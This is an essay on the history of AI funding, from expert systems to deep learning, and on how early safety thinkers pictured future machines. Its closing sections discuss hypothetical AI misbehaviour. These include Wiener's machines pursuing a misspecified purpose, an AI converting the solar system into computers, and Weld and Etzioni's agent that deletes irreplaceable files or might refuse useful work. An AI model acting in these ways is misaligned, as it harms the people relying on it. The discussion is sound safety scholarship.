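The expert-systems boom began with the commercial success of XCON, a program that the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into lists of compatible parts. The program started with 480 rules. DEC later put its yearly savings from XCON and a sister program at over $40 million. Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group had pioneered expert systems, maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional.

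Japan's government moved first, launching the Fifth Generation project in 1982 through its Ministry of International Trade and Industry. The popular history site Brewminate describes the project as a ten-year plan for parallel computers capable of logical inference. Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response, warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in television and motorcycle manufacturing, unless the US government invested massively in expert systems. He co-founded three companies, so he had a good deal to gain.

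Some American funding was an explicit response to Japan. Haigh says in Communications of the ACM that fear of Japan "unlocked the public purse", and that the government sponsored a research consortium of American companies to counter the Japanese threat. The link to Japan is less clear for DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which the agency announced in 1983 with a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years. DARPA justified the programme to Congress by its direct military uses: an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a system for managing naval air battles. The National Research Council attributes the programme mainly to pressure for military relevance, which had been growing since 1969. Japan probably influenced the programme's timing and size more than its contents.

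Less evidence connects the European programmes to Japan. Haigh attributes Britain's Alvey programme and the European Community's ESPRIT to a widespread belief among politicians that leadership in computing would soon matter more than traditional manufacturing. The timing is equally consistent with a reply to Japan and a shared reaction to cheap microcomputers. Britain's change of direction is striking because Lighthill had advised against ambitious AI research only a decade earlier, although he had supported practical work on industrial automation and wrote before XCON existed.

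The National Research Council reprints federal spending figures, compiled by Goldstein in 1992, that show the size of the American response. The figures include Strategic Computing and combine basic and applied research.

| Federal AI research, $ million | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 77.6 | 112.1 | 179.0 | 179.5 | 187.0 |
| Rest of the Defense Department | 11.0 | 20.5 | 38.5 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
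| Civilian agencies | 17.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 45.0 |
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252.0 | 257.0 | 274.0 |
| DARPA's share | 73% | 71% | 71% | 70% | 68% |

DARPA was still about as dominant as it had been in the 1960s. Strategic Computing alone accounted for $49 million of the total in 1984 and $115 million in 1988. But the other agencies' spending grew faster than DARPA's, from $28 million to $87 million. The budget totals don't show whether those agencies were following DARPA or were impressed by the same results.

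### Why expert systems proved brittle

An expert system has only the knowledge people have written into it. MYCIN's rules could rank drugs for a given organism, but if bacteria in a hospital became resistant to one of those drugs, the program would keep recommending it with the same certainty until somebody edited the rule. A human specialist would notice that patients were not recovering. John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, called such systems "brittle" because a small advance in knowledge or a change in practice could make them obsolete or too narrow to use.

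Companies therefore had to keep paying for expertise after they had automated it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. DEC could probably afford them, since even at $100,000 each they would have cost about $6 million a year, far less than the savings it advertised. But most companies had no application as valuable as XCON, and a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which start-ups turned into products at about the same time, after crucial work at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley. Relational databases became standard in large companies, whereas many buyers of expert-system software never developed the skills to use it well.

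The most ambitious attempt at a solution was Cyc, a project to give a program enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Its leader, Doug Lenat, estimated that entering the knowledge would take about 2,000 years of human work. His team found that they could not make all of the knowledge consistent, but the project continued and eventually accumulated some 30 million rules.

The market for LISP machines failed for a different reason. LISP was the main programming language of symbolic AI, and several firms sold expensive computers with processors designed to run it. Demand depended heavily on Strategic Computing. General-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, improved so quickly that they undermined the specialised machines. Software companies also produced expert-system tools for cheaper computers, so customers could lose interest in LISP machines and still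 believe in expert systems. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the cheap computers that displaced expert systems later helped researchers run neural networks with many layers.

DARPA had planned Strategic Computing on the assumption that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. The program's work on speech went well, but contractors struggled to meet the milestones for its main military projects, and DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. The agency then turned its computing research towards high-performance numerical work. Expert systems remained in use, however, and the National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate of more than 12,000 stand-alone systems.

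### How much of the boom was herding?

The case for herding is stronger here than for the perceptron, because governments cited a rival's spending and warnings were public early. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University described a scenario in which the big programmes failed, every start-up collapsed and money for AI dried up. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called expert systems the first real commercial products of AI but said that overcoming their serious weaknesses would take "fundamental breakthroughs". Federal spending on AI rose 60 percent the next year.

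But DARPA had its own evidence about expert systems. It had helped to pay for the early ones at Stanford and for the programming language behind XCON, and XCON was producing savings before DARPA spent most of the money. It wrongly assumed that success on narrow tasks would carry over to pilots' assistants and battle management. This was overconfidence in its own evidence, not an information cascade, in which followers set their own evidence aside. The fear of Japan does count as herding under Bikhchandani and Sharma's definition, but it need not have distorted anyone's technical judgement.

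Private companies show more signs of herding. Large corporations rushed to set up AI groups, and many discovered only after buying the software that they needed new specialists to maintain it, which they would have learned from a small trial. Investors in LISP machines had better reason for their bets, since Strategic Computing was creating real customers for the machines. Overall, American public funding again reflects one dominant funder, this time one that was in a race and had too much faith in good early results. Herding probably added to the boom, most clearly among corporate buyers. Whether it influenced Alvey remains an open question.

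### DARPA returns to neural networks

In the mid-1980s researchers popularised a practical way to train neural networks with several layers, and interest in the field revived. About 1,500 people attended a neural network conference in San Diego in June 1987, and in October DARPA began a study of the field, directed by Widrow. The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. Olazaran reports that DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year instead of the proposed $49 million. That was less than a tenth of DARPA's total spending on AI.

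DARPA's deputy director of research, Craig Fields, admitted that the programme was a gamble. Small neural networks had shown modest results on small problems, and there was not yet theory to show that large ones would do well on large problems. One of the programme's aims was therefore to compare neural networks directly with symbolic AI and other established methods on tasks such as recognising targets and continuous speech. This gave DARPA a way to collect its own evidence before committing hundreds of millions. The study behind the programme was less independent, because Widrow and some of its technical consultants were leading advocates of neural networks.

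Because DARPA had long supported symbolic AI, its interest also made neural networks respectable. By 1989 most large American research agencies, including ONR, NASA and the National Science Foundation, had neural network programmes, as did the European Community and several European governments. Some may have followed DARPA's example, but by then they could also judge the field by several years of published results.

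## Neural networks, brain projects and the concentration on deep learning

By the time DARPA returned to neural networks, the field had revived without help from any large funder. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the work that became deep learning, began a doctorate at Edinburgh in the early 1970s under a supervisor who had published on neural networks. Hinton told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that the supervisor switched to symbolic AI at about the time Hinton arrived and spent five years urging him to do the same. Hinton thought Britain had "only room for one ideology". He found no suitable post there and moved to San Diego, where two psychologists took neural networks seriously.

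Yann LeCun had a similar experience in France. He told Mitchell that when he searched the literature as a student in about 1980, the only recent work he could find came from Japan. He also noticed that some Western researchers had continued the work under other names that sounded more respectable, such as "statistical pattern recognition".

### How the training problem was solved

Backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, revived the field. It works out a correction for every weight from one run forwards through the network and one backwards. The more obvious method is to change one weight slightly, run the examples again, and keep the change if the error falls, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs to try each weight once.

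Take the smallest possible case, with one input x, one intermediate unit whose output is h = f(wx), and a final output y = vh. If the correct answer is t and the error is E = ½(y − t)², then a small change in the first weight, w, changes the error at the rate

(y − t) × v × f′(wx) × x

The first factor is how far the output was from the correct answer. The second is the strength of the connection between the intermediate unit and the output. f′ is the slope of the unit's function. In a deeper network, the calculation multiplies more factors of the same kind, layer by layer, starting from the output.

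According to LeCun, researchers in the 1960s missed this mainly because their units were switches that output 0 or 1. The slope of a switch is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the product is zero and gives the training program no information about which way to move w.

Several people discovered backpropagation independently. *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) collects their recollections. Paul Werbos had the method by about 1972, as a doctoral student at Harvard, but his committee was unconvinced. Minsky declined to help because biologists held that neurons output only ones and zeros. Werbos lost his funding and lived for three months on very little food. Apart from his thesis, he did not publish the algorithm until 1982. Hinton resisted it from 1982 to 1985. He preferred another design and argued that backpropagation would get stuck in solutions that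 were only locally best. He then tried it, and in 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* that it worked.

So the scientists who knew most about neural networks also misjudged the method, for technical reasons that seemed good at the time. More funding might have helped Werbos, but it would not have changed Hinton's mind.

### CIFAR's small bet

In 1987 Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' work on missile defence, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Another reason was a fellowship from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit funded mostly by governments. Canada's main science funding agency, NSERC, also supported him.

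Meanwhile Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, hired LeCun in 1988. It gave him a large computer and about 7,000 images of handwritten digits from postal codes. LeCun says that within two months his network had beaten every earlier result on those images. By 1996 commercial machines were using the technology to read cheques.

Neural networks then fell out of favour again. Hinton's slides for a University of Toronto talk, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, give the reason as "On modest-sized datasets other machine learning methods work better". The expert-systems bust had also cut grants for AI generally, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. Communications of the ACM describes this as a time when AI became more varied. Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, Judea Pearl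 developed networks that reasoned with probabilities, and other researchers bred programs by simulated evolution. The loss of money and prestige had weakened the old consensus, which allowed this variety.

In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which received about $10 million over ten years. Divided among the roughly fifteen researchers who attended the meeting where the group made its case, the money comes to some $67,000 a year each. That might pay for a research assistant but not a laboratory, though the programme did support a community of researchers. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists LeCun, Andrew Ng and Max Welling among the early members and describes a summer school that started in 2005 with 28 participants.

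CIFAR, a small funder, backed the eventual winner when most computer scientists thought neural networks were hopeless. Its choice was certainly independent, but it rested on thin evidence. Mel Silverman, who recommended programmes for funding, was a physician by training. He liked the group's ambition and persistence, and he noticed that everyone went quiet when Hinton spoke, which showed Hinton's reputation among people who already agreed with him. CIFAR made a good guess, but other small funders have presumably made similar guesses about other outsiders and been wrong, without anyone writing about it.

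CIFAR was also not the only source of support. In his slides, Hinton credits NSERC alongside CIFAR for the whole period from 1987 to 2017. Universities paid the researchers' salaries, and Jürgen Schmidhuber led another important group in Switzerland. The most expensive ingredients, graphics chips and the data on the internet, came from elsewhere. Liu argues that ideas "can't be lost" because people keep reinventing them until computers are good enough. If so, deep learning would probably have arrived without CIFAR, but some years later. A small grant can keep an approach alive when its next steps are cheap. It would do much less for an approach that needs its own chips or a large experiment before it can produce results.

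### Three larger bets on the brain

CIFAR's programme set out to learn from the brain, but its members judged their systems on tasks such as recognising images. Three much larger projects tried to follow biology more closely.

The European Union chose the Human Brain Project in January 2013 as one of two flagship research programmes. The project was expected to cost about €1.2 billion over ten years, with roughly half coming from the European Commission. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer. A working simulation would have come close to whole brain emulation, one of the routes to advanced AI that early safety thinkers considered.

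In July 2014 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, which more than 800 people eventually signed. They objected that the project's approach was too narrow, and that its leaders had removed research on cognition from the core programme and made decisions without enough openness. They asked for an independent review and threatened to boycott the project. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015. The project then replaced its small executive board and shifted from simulation towards building shared tools.

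The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a data and computing service called EBRAINS, and two large machines built from brain-like chips, but it did not simulate a human brain.

DARPA's SyNAPSE programme, which started in 2008, paid for brain-like chips that signal in pulses. The agency spent roughly $100 million, about half of it on work at IBM. IBM's long-term goal was a machine with 10 billion artificial neurons and 100 trillion connections that used one kilowatt of power. In 2014 the company presented TrueNorth, a chip with one million neurons and 256 million connections that ran on about 0.07 watts.

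Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would have supplied the 10 billion neurons using only 700 watts, but reaching 100 trillion connections would have taken about 390,000 chips and 27 kilowatts. The chip was an advance in efficiency, but it could not learn by itself, so engineers had to train networks on ordinary computers and copy the weights over. The same IBM group dropped the pulses in its next major chip, NorthPole, which runs conventional deep learning networks.

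The third project was MICrONS, which the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started in 2016 with a budget of about $100 million. It aimed to discover how the brain learns and use those methods to improve machine learning. Spice (2016) reports that Carnegie Mellon's share was $12 million over five years. In 2025 scientists published the main result, a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. They had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. This was a landmark for neuroscience, but it has had little visible effect on how companies build AI. So far AI has mostly helped the neuroscience instead, because the researchers needed deep learning to trace the wiring.

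The EU alone spent dozens of times more on the Human Brain Project than CIFAR spent on Hinton's programme, so public funders were not all rushing into deep learning in 2013. The project, Europe's most expensive alternative, failed at its original goal for reasons other than a lack of money. After the open letter's public and well-informed criticism, the Commission changed the project's management and aims but kept funding it. This looks more like commitment to a ten-year plan than like a cascade, because the Commission's decision did not depend on another funder's choice.

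### Why deep learning won

In 2009 Hinton's students built a network that recognised the basic sounds of speech better than existing commercial technology. Hemmadi reports in *Canada helped lay the foundations for today's AI boom* (2023) that Hinton offered the method, and a student to explain it, to Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, and that the company declined. The student went to Google, which put the technology into its Android phones.

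In 2012, a result in a public contest called ImageNet changed most people's minds about neural networks. Programs trained on about 1.2 million examples, then had five guesses to label each photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. A network built by Hinton and two students got all five guesses wrong for 15 percent of the photographs, compared with 26 percent for the best rival.

This victory has two well-known explanations. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, which can all be done at the same time. Graphics chips are suited to this work because they have to calculate the colours of many points on a screen at once. An expert system gains much less from them because each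 rule it applies may depend on the result of the previous one.

In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion connections. A year later a Stanford group trained a network of the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), gave the other explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers like to build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but that such programs eventually stop improving and the breakthrough comes from general methods of search and learning that improve with more computing power.

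IBM's work on speech recognition in the 1970s used no neural networks. Fred Jelinek's group used 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed for an antitrust case, to estimate which words tend to follow which. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe needed a night to process each sentence.

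Sutton's argument also helps to explain why neural networks fell behind in the 1990s and succeeded later. The standard support vector machine, one of their main rivals, compares every training example with every other. Going from 5,000 examples to 1.2 million, a 240-fold increase, multiplies the number of pairs by about 57,600. Training a neural network involves processing examples one after another, so each pass takes only 240 times as much work. Shortcuts exist for support vector machines, but the method, which had done better on small datasets, became hard to use on large ones.

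On Hooker's account, another design might have won if different hardware had been cheap and had suited it. On Sutton's, computing power would have become cheap in some form anyway, and a method that learned from data would have beaten hand-written rules. I doubt hand-written rules could have won on any hardware, given how much work expert systems took to maintain and how far Cyc fell short, but the choice among learning methods looks more accidental.

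Sutton and Hooker both explain the concentration on deep learning without assuming that funders copied one another. Sutton's explanation is that funders backed deep learning because the evidence favoured it. Hooker attributes the concentration to lock-in, and if that is correct, deep learning's success is a poor guide to what another design could do on chips designed for it.

### Is AI research getting narrower?

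Klinger and colleagues tried to measure whether the success of deep learning had made research less varied. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where scientists share work before peer review. To find the AI papers, they started with about 89,000 in four core AI categories and added others that used the same terms unusually often. AI research had grown very fast. Of the AI papers they found, 94 percent dated from after 2012, and AI papers made up a fifth of everything posted in the first half of 2020.

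A topic model, a program that groups words that tend to appear in the same abstracts, then sorted the vocabulary into 750 topics. The researchers removed 193 that were too generic, and kept topics such as recommendation systems, medical scans and theorem proving. They measured diversity in three ways:

- **Balance** is how evenly papers are spread over topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so four equal topics give 0.25, while one topic with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each give 0.52. A higher number means less diversity.
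- **Weitzman diversity** arranges the topics in a tree by similarity and adds up the distances between them. It ignores how many papers each topic has, so a few papers on very unusual topics can raise it.
- **Rao-Stirling diversity** combines the two. For each pair of topics it multiplies their shares by the distance between them, and then adds up the results. A field split evenly between two topics scores 0.05 if they are 0.2 apart and 0.20 if they are 0.8 apart.

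Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 but stopped rising from 2017. Weitzman diversity grew earlier and also levelled off in most versions. Klinger and colleagues got broadly similar results when they repeated the analysis with another way of finding AI papers, another topic model, and equal numbers of papers from each year. Stagnation after a rise describes these findings better than the "narrowing" in the study's title, which is phrased as a question.

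In repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group, papers with a company author were less diverse than the rest on all three measures. Companies concentrated on language, vision, online advertising and the hardware for deep learning, and did less work on health, ethics and symbolic methods.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. In a comparison of 188 organisations that adjusted for how much each published, companies' research was usually less diverse, but the difference was statistically significant in only five of the 18 versions of the test. The narrowest institutions included Google and Microsoft, but also Berkeley and the three universities that ARPA had favoured in the 1960s, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

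Company papers also had more influence, averaging about 26 citations against 14 for other papers. After adjusting for year, topic and number of institutions, they still received roughly twice as many. Companies could narrow the whole field through this influence, but citations don't show whether anyone changed direction because of a company's paper.

This study's main weakness as a measure of herding is that its topics are mostly subjects, not ways of building AI. If a field began with half its papers on proving theorems by logic and half on recognising images by statistics, and everyone later used neural networks, with equal numbers of papers on images, speech, translation and medicine, the sum of the squared topic shares would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. That counts as an increase in diversity, although the number of methods would have fallen from two to one. Something like this may have happened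 between 2012 and 2017, when measured diversity rose as deep learning spread. The shrinking share of papers on topics typical of symbolic AI is the more direct sign of concentration in the data.

The data also end more than two years before ChatGPT. Newer figures mostly show who builds AI, not how varied the research is. Stanford HAI's index for 2025 attributes nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry, up from 60 percent in 2023. If companies still study a narrower range of topics than universities do, that shift should have narrowed the field further, but someone would need to repeat the topic study to confirm it.

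### Where the money is in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, went public on November 19, 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The total, about $81 billion, is roughly 8,000 times what CIFAR gave Hinton's programme over ten years. The offering also matters to safety funders, some of whom depend on donors with money in AI companies.

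Companies that are betting on other designs have raised much less, although their funding rounds would have looked enormous a few years ago.

| Company | What it is trying to build | Money raised | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change | $1.03 billion | March 2026 |
| World Labs | models of three-dimensional spaces | $1 billion | February 2026 |
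| Ineffable Intelligence | systems that learn mainly from their own experience, by reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion | April 2026 |
| Unconventional AI | brain-inspired computers that use far less energy | $475 million | December 2025 |

These four rounds add up to about $3.6 billion, a little over 4% of Anthropic's offering. The list is incomplete, and the companies may have raised more since. The comparison also understates the funding gap between large language models and the alternatives, because Anthropic is only one of several companies building large language models.

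Still, LeCun, the executive chairman of AMI Labs, has raised a billion dollars, a hundred times CIFAR's ten-year budget, to work on world models outside the herd he complains about. Investors in a full-blown cascade would not have given him the money. Nobody knows yet how much computing power a world model needs before it shows its advantages, so it is unclear whether a billion dollars is enough.

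All four companies also rely on neural networks in some form, so these are mostly bets on different architectures within deep learning. The differences could still matter for safety. In a design that LeCun published in 2022, the system predicts outcomes, a separate module scores them, and the system plans its actions to get the best score. An engineer could find at least part of the system's goal in that module, which is not possible with a language model.

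### Did results come before the money?

The best argument that the concentration on deep learning wasn't herding is that the results came first. The speech result dates from 2009 and the ImageNet result from 2012. In March 2013, Google bought the company that Hinton had formed with two students. The Logic reports that Canada's government announced $125 million for a national AI strategy in 2017, after American companies had begun hiring away Canadian researchers. Anyone could check the ImageNet result, and it came from a contest in which rival methods were tested on equal terms. Companies that acted on it were using evidence, even if they all relied on the same result.

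The results since then have been far stronger. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In October the company released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Investors who backed deep learning in 2020, despite critics' predictions that it would never manage rigorous reasoning, turned out to be right. Investors today can back it because of these results, without copying anyone else.

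Deep learning's good results don't show how other approaches would have done with similar resources. After 2012 the money, chips and students went to deep learning, so it was bound to produce most of the new evidence. The same thing happens in Zollman's simulations, where nobody tests a method once everyone has dropped it. The comparison was fairest in 2012, when one neural network and its rivals had the same photographs and fairly modest computers, and it has become less fair every year since.

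The successes also involve methods other than neural networks. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a version in Lean, a program that checks each step by explicit logical rules. Klinger and colleagues similarly note that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with an older method of searching through possible moves. Methods outside the dominant approach can contribute to it even if they never succeed on their own.

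Deep learning's results also justify choosing it more easily than they justify the amount invested in it. A company that sees a rival order a larger data centre may order one too for fear of falling behind, whatever returns it expects. Governments have a similar motive. Hinton's slides list "stop the brain drain" among the goals of Toronto's Vector Institute, and supporters quickly raised about $190 million for the institute from governments and industry. Spending out of fear of rivals, as funders also did over Japan in the 1980s, does not mean that anyone undervalued evidence about which kind of AI works.

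Premise 1 is therefore a weak explanation of why funders chose deep learning after 2012. They mostly agreed because the public evidence was strong, and lock-in then made it expensive to choose anything else. Herding more plausibly helps explain why they have spent so much on it so quickly.

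## Which machines early safety thinkers had in mind

Premises 2 and 3 concern the kind of future AI that safety thinkers had in mind. Some early writers studied transparent programs that carry out a hand-written goal to the letter, so that one loophole could be fatal. Others described machines that learn, and in the 1960s one of them forecast a giant neural network. Critics often describe the safety thinkers' picture as symbolic AI, which fits only the first group.

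For each text, it matters where the machine's goals come from, whether people can read its reasoning, whether it rewrites itself, and what the author's purpose was. A forecast of what engineers will build is wrong if they build something else. An idealisation deliberately leaves out detail, as when a physicist works out how fast a sledge would go down a slope without friction. The answer is still useful if the real slope has little friction. An author may also borrow the methods of the day because they are available, without expecting them to last.

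### Learning machines in the 1960s

Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took his main example from IBM's checkers programs. In the simplest version, such a program gives each possible move a score:

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + …

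The programmers chose the factors, but the program set the weights itself by reviewing past games and finding the weights that best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener concluded that programmers lose track of how such a machine reaches its decisions. They might work it out eventually, but the machine is so fast that they could be too late to intervene. He imagined a factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine for fighting a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice national survival. Wiener therefore argued that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine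 is "the purpose which we really desire".

In Wiener's examples, people supply the purpose and the machine learns how to pursue it. Such machines are closer to reinforcement learning than to MYCIN, and Wiener was extrapolating from programs that already existed.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The argument does not depend on how the machine works. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them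 how to control it.

Good believed the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and learn from positive and negative reinforcement, so that teaching it would resemble teaching a child. He reasoned that the brain, with about five billion neurons in the cortex alone, does far more things at once than any computer, so even computers a million times faster than neurons would probably need to work in parallel. He suggested connecting artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, with stronger connections tuned more accurately. He thought $100 billion might pay for simulating a whole brain, at ten dollars per neuron.

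Apart from the radio transmitters, Good's description fits the general direction AI took half a century later fairly well. He also suggested that scientific imagination might depend more on ordinary language than on formal logic. He did not claim to be sure of any of this, and he declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. He finished the text in 1964, when ARPA's money was going mainly to symbolic AI.

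### Reading and checking the rules

Over the next two decades, researchers who worried about mistakes by AI mostly worked on programs they already had. MYCIN's developers, for example, wanted doctors to be able to question its advice. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how this worked. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then displayed the rule it was trying to apply: it had already established the organism's shape, staining and use of oxygen, and if the infection came from outside the hospital, there was strong evidence for a particular family of gut bacteria. A second WHY displayed the larger goal this conclusion would serve. HOW displayed the rules behind an earlier conclusion, or reminded the doctor, "You said so".

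MYCIN could print its rules, but *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later account by members of the project, notes that the system lacked the underlying medical knowledge that would show why a rule was true.

TEIRESIAS, a program by Randall Davis, used the same rules to help a specialist correct MYCIN. In a demonstration in Davis (1979), *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, MYCIN wrongly lists the bacterium *Pseudomonas* as a likely cause of an infection because Davis had deleted one of its rules. TEIRESIAS finds the rule that produced the error, which treats an undetermined family for the organism as weak evidence for *Pseudomonas*. The specialist replies that MYCIN should have determined the family. TEIRESIAS then lists the rules that could have done so and the condition that made each one fail. The specialist finds nothing wrong with them, concludes that a rule is missing, and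 types a new one in English.

Davis explicitly assumed an architecture in which a specialist could understand both how the program reasoned and the form in which it stored knowledge. He also assumed that the general method of reasoning already worked and only the medical knowledge needed correction.

TEIRESIAS could help only after a case had gone wrong. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described a program that found errors without running any patient cases. It checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. The program collected all the rules that set the same dose, listed every combination of the conditions they mentioned, and looked for combinations with no rule or with rules that disagreed.

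One of its tables covers the drug Cytoxan. The dose depends on whether the patient's blood counts call for a reduction, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. Each condition has two possible values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The checker found four that had problems or potential problems:

- In one, two rules gave the same dose. This was harmless, but could cause trouble if someone later edited only one of them.
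- In another, two rules gave different doses to a patient with low blood counts who was in a later cycle and had just had radiation. One reduced the dose because of the blood counts and the other did not. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so the patient's dose would have depended on the order in which it tried them.
- Two had no rule at all. Both involved patients with low blood counts who had not just had radiation.

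A doctor still had to decide which gaps mattered, because some combinations never occur in practice. But Suwa and colleagues could cover every case the rules distinguish, which testing seldom does. Their method needs explicit rules and a short list of conditions. A single table with 20 yes-or-no conditions would have more than a million combinations.

### A planner that tidies up

MYCIN and ONCOCIN gave advice, and people decided whether to follow it. By the 1990s researchers were building software that acted by itself. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software agent that is told to free up disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni wanted to turn part of that law into something a symbolic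 planner could use.

Besides a goal and descriptions of what each action changes, Weld and Etzioni gave the planner two instructions. For a condition C and a plan with n steps, these mean:

- **dont-disturb(C):** if C is true at the start, it must still be true after every step from 1 to n.
- **restore(C):** if C is true at the start, it must be true again after step n, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

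Suppose dont-disturb applies to the condition "this item is on tape or is still a file", and the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. After the deletion paper.tex would no longer be a file, so the condition would fail unless there was a copy on tape. The planner has four possible responses:

1. It can go ahead if the effect was already true at the start. Here it was not, because the file existed.
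2. If the action does harm only in certain circumstances, the planner can make sure those circumstances do not arise. But deletion always removes the file.
3. It can add a step that makes the effect acceptable, such as copying paper.tex to tape.
4. It can reject the action and look for another way to free up space.

If no plan passes the test, the agent disobeys the order.

Restore is for cases where dont-disturb would be too strict. For example, an agent must uncompress old mail files before it can search them. Dont-disturb would forbid this, whereas restore allows it as long as the agent compresses the files again afterwards. The agent puts safety first, then the user's orders, then tidiness, so it leaves a file uncompressed if the user wants that.

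Both instructions compare the world only with its state at the start, so the agent need not fix problems that already existed. Any set of these instructions is also consistent, because an agent that does nothing obeys them all. The instructions therefore leave out the part of Asimov's law about harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered an agent that would also stop people from harming themselves, but they expected users to find it extremely annoying. The agent might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

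The method assumes that the agent knows the starting state completely and correctly, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly the effects in its description. None of these assumptions would hold for a household robot. Weld and Etzioni knew this, but they chose classical planning because it was familiar and nobody could yet build Asimov's robots. They did not claim to have found the right way to represent harm. Their work is the clearest case of safety researchers borrowing the symbolic methods of their day, but they were not predicting that future agents would work this way.

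### Friendly AI and the search for a goal system

Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, had future machines in mind. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) discusses AI that makes plans in the real world, improves itself, and may soon far exceed human ability. He therefore ruled out safety measures that would work only while the AI had limited intelligence or false beliefs. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force.

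Yudkowsky wanted nearly the opposite of the hand-written goal that critics have in mind. In his view, a perfectly Friendly AI would not need instructions for every situation, and would do the right thing even if a programmer had described it wrongly. He discussed an objection in which an AI is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous maths problem, and converts the whole solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone. He replied that anyone who hears the story knows this is unfriendly behaviour, so an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might not need a perfect definition of friendliness. In the plan that Burden summarises, the AI's main goal is to become more friendly, and it refines its idea of friendliness through experience.

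Programmers would therefore design the goal system by hand, and the AI would learn much of that system's content. The Alignment Forum's summary of *Creating Friendly AI* says that the book is about designing goal systems, not the architecture of intelligence. But designing a goal system separately from the rest of the mind assumes an architecture that has a separate goal system, and a neural network with goals spread across its weights does not have one.

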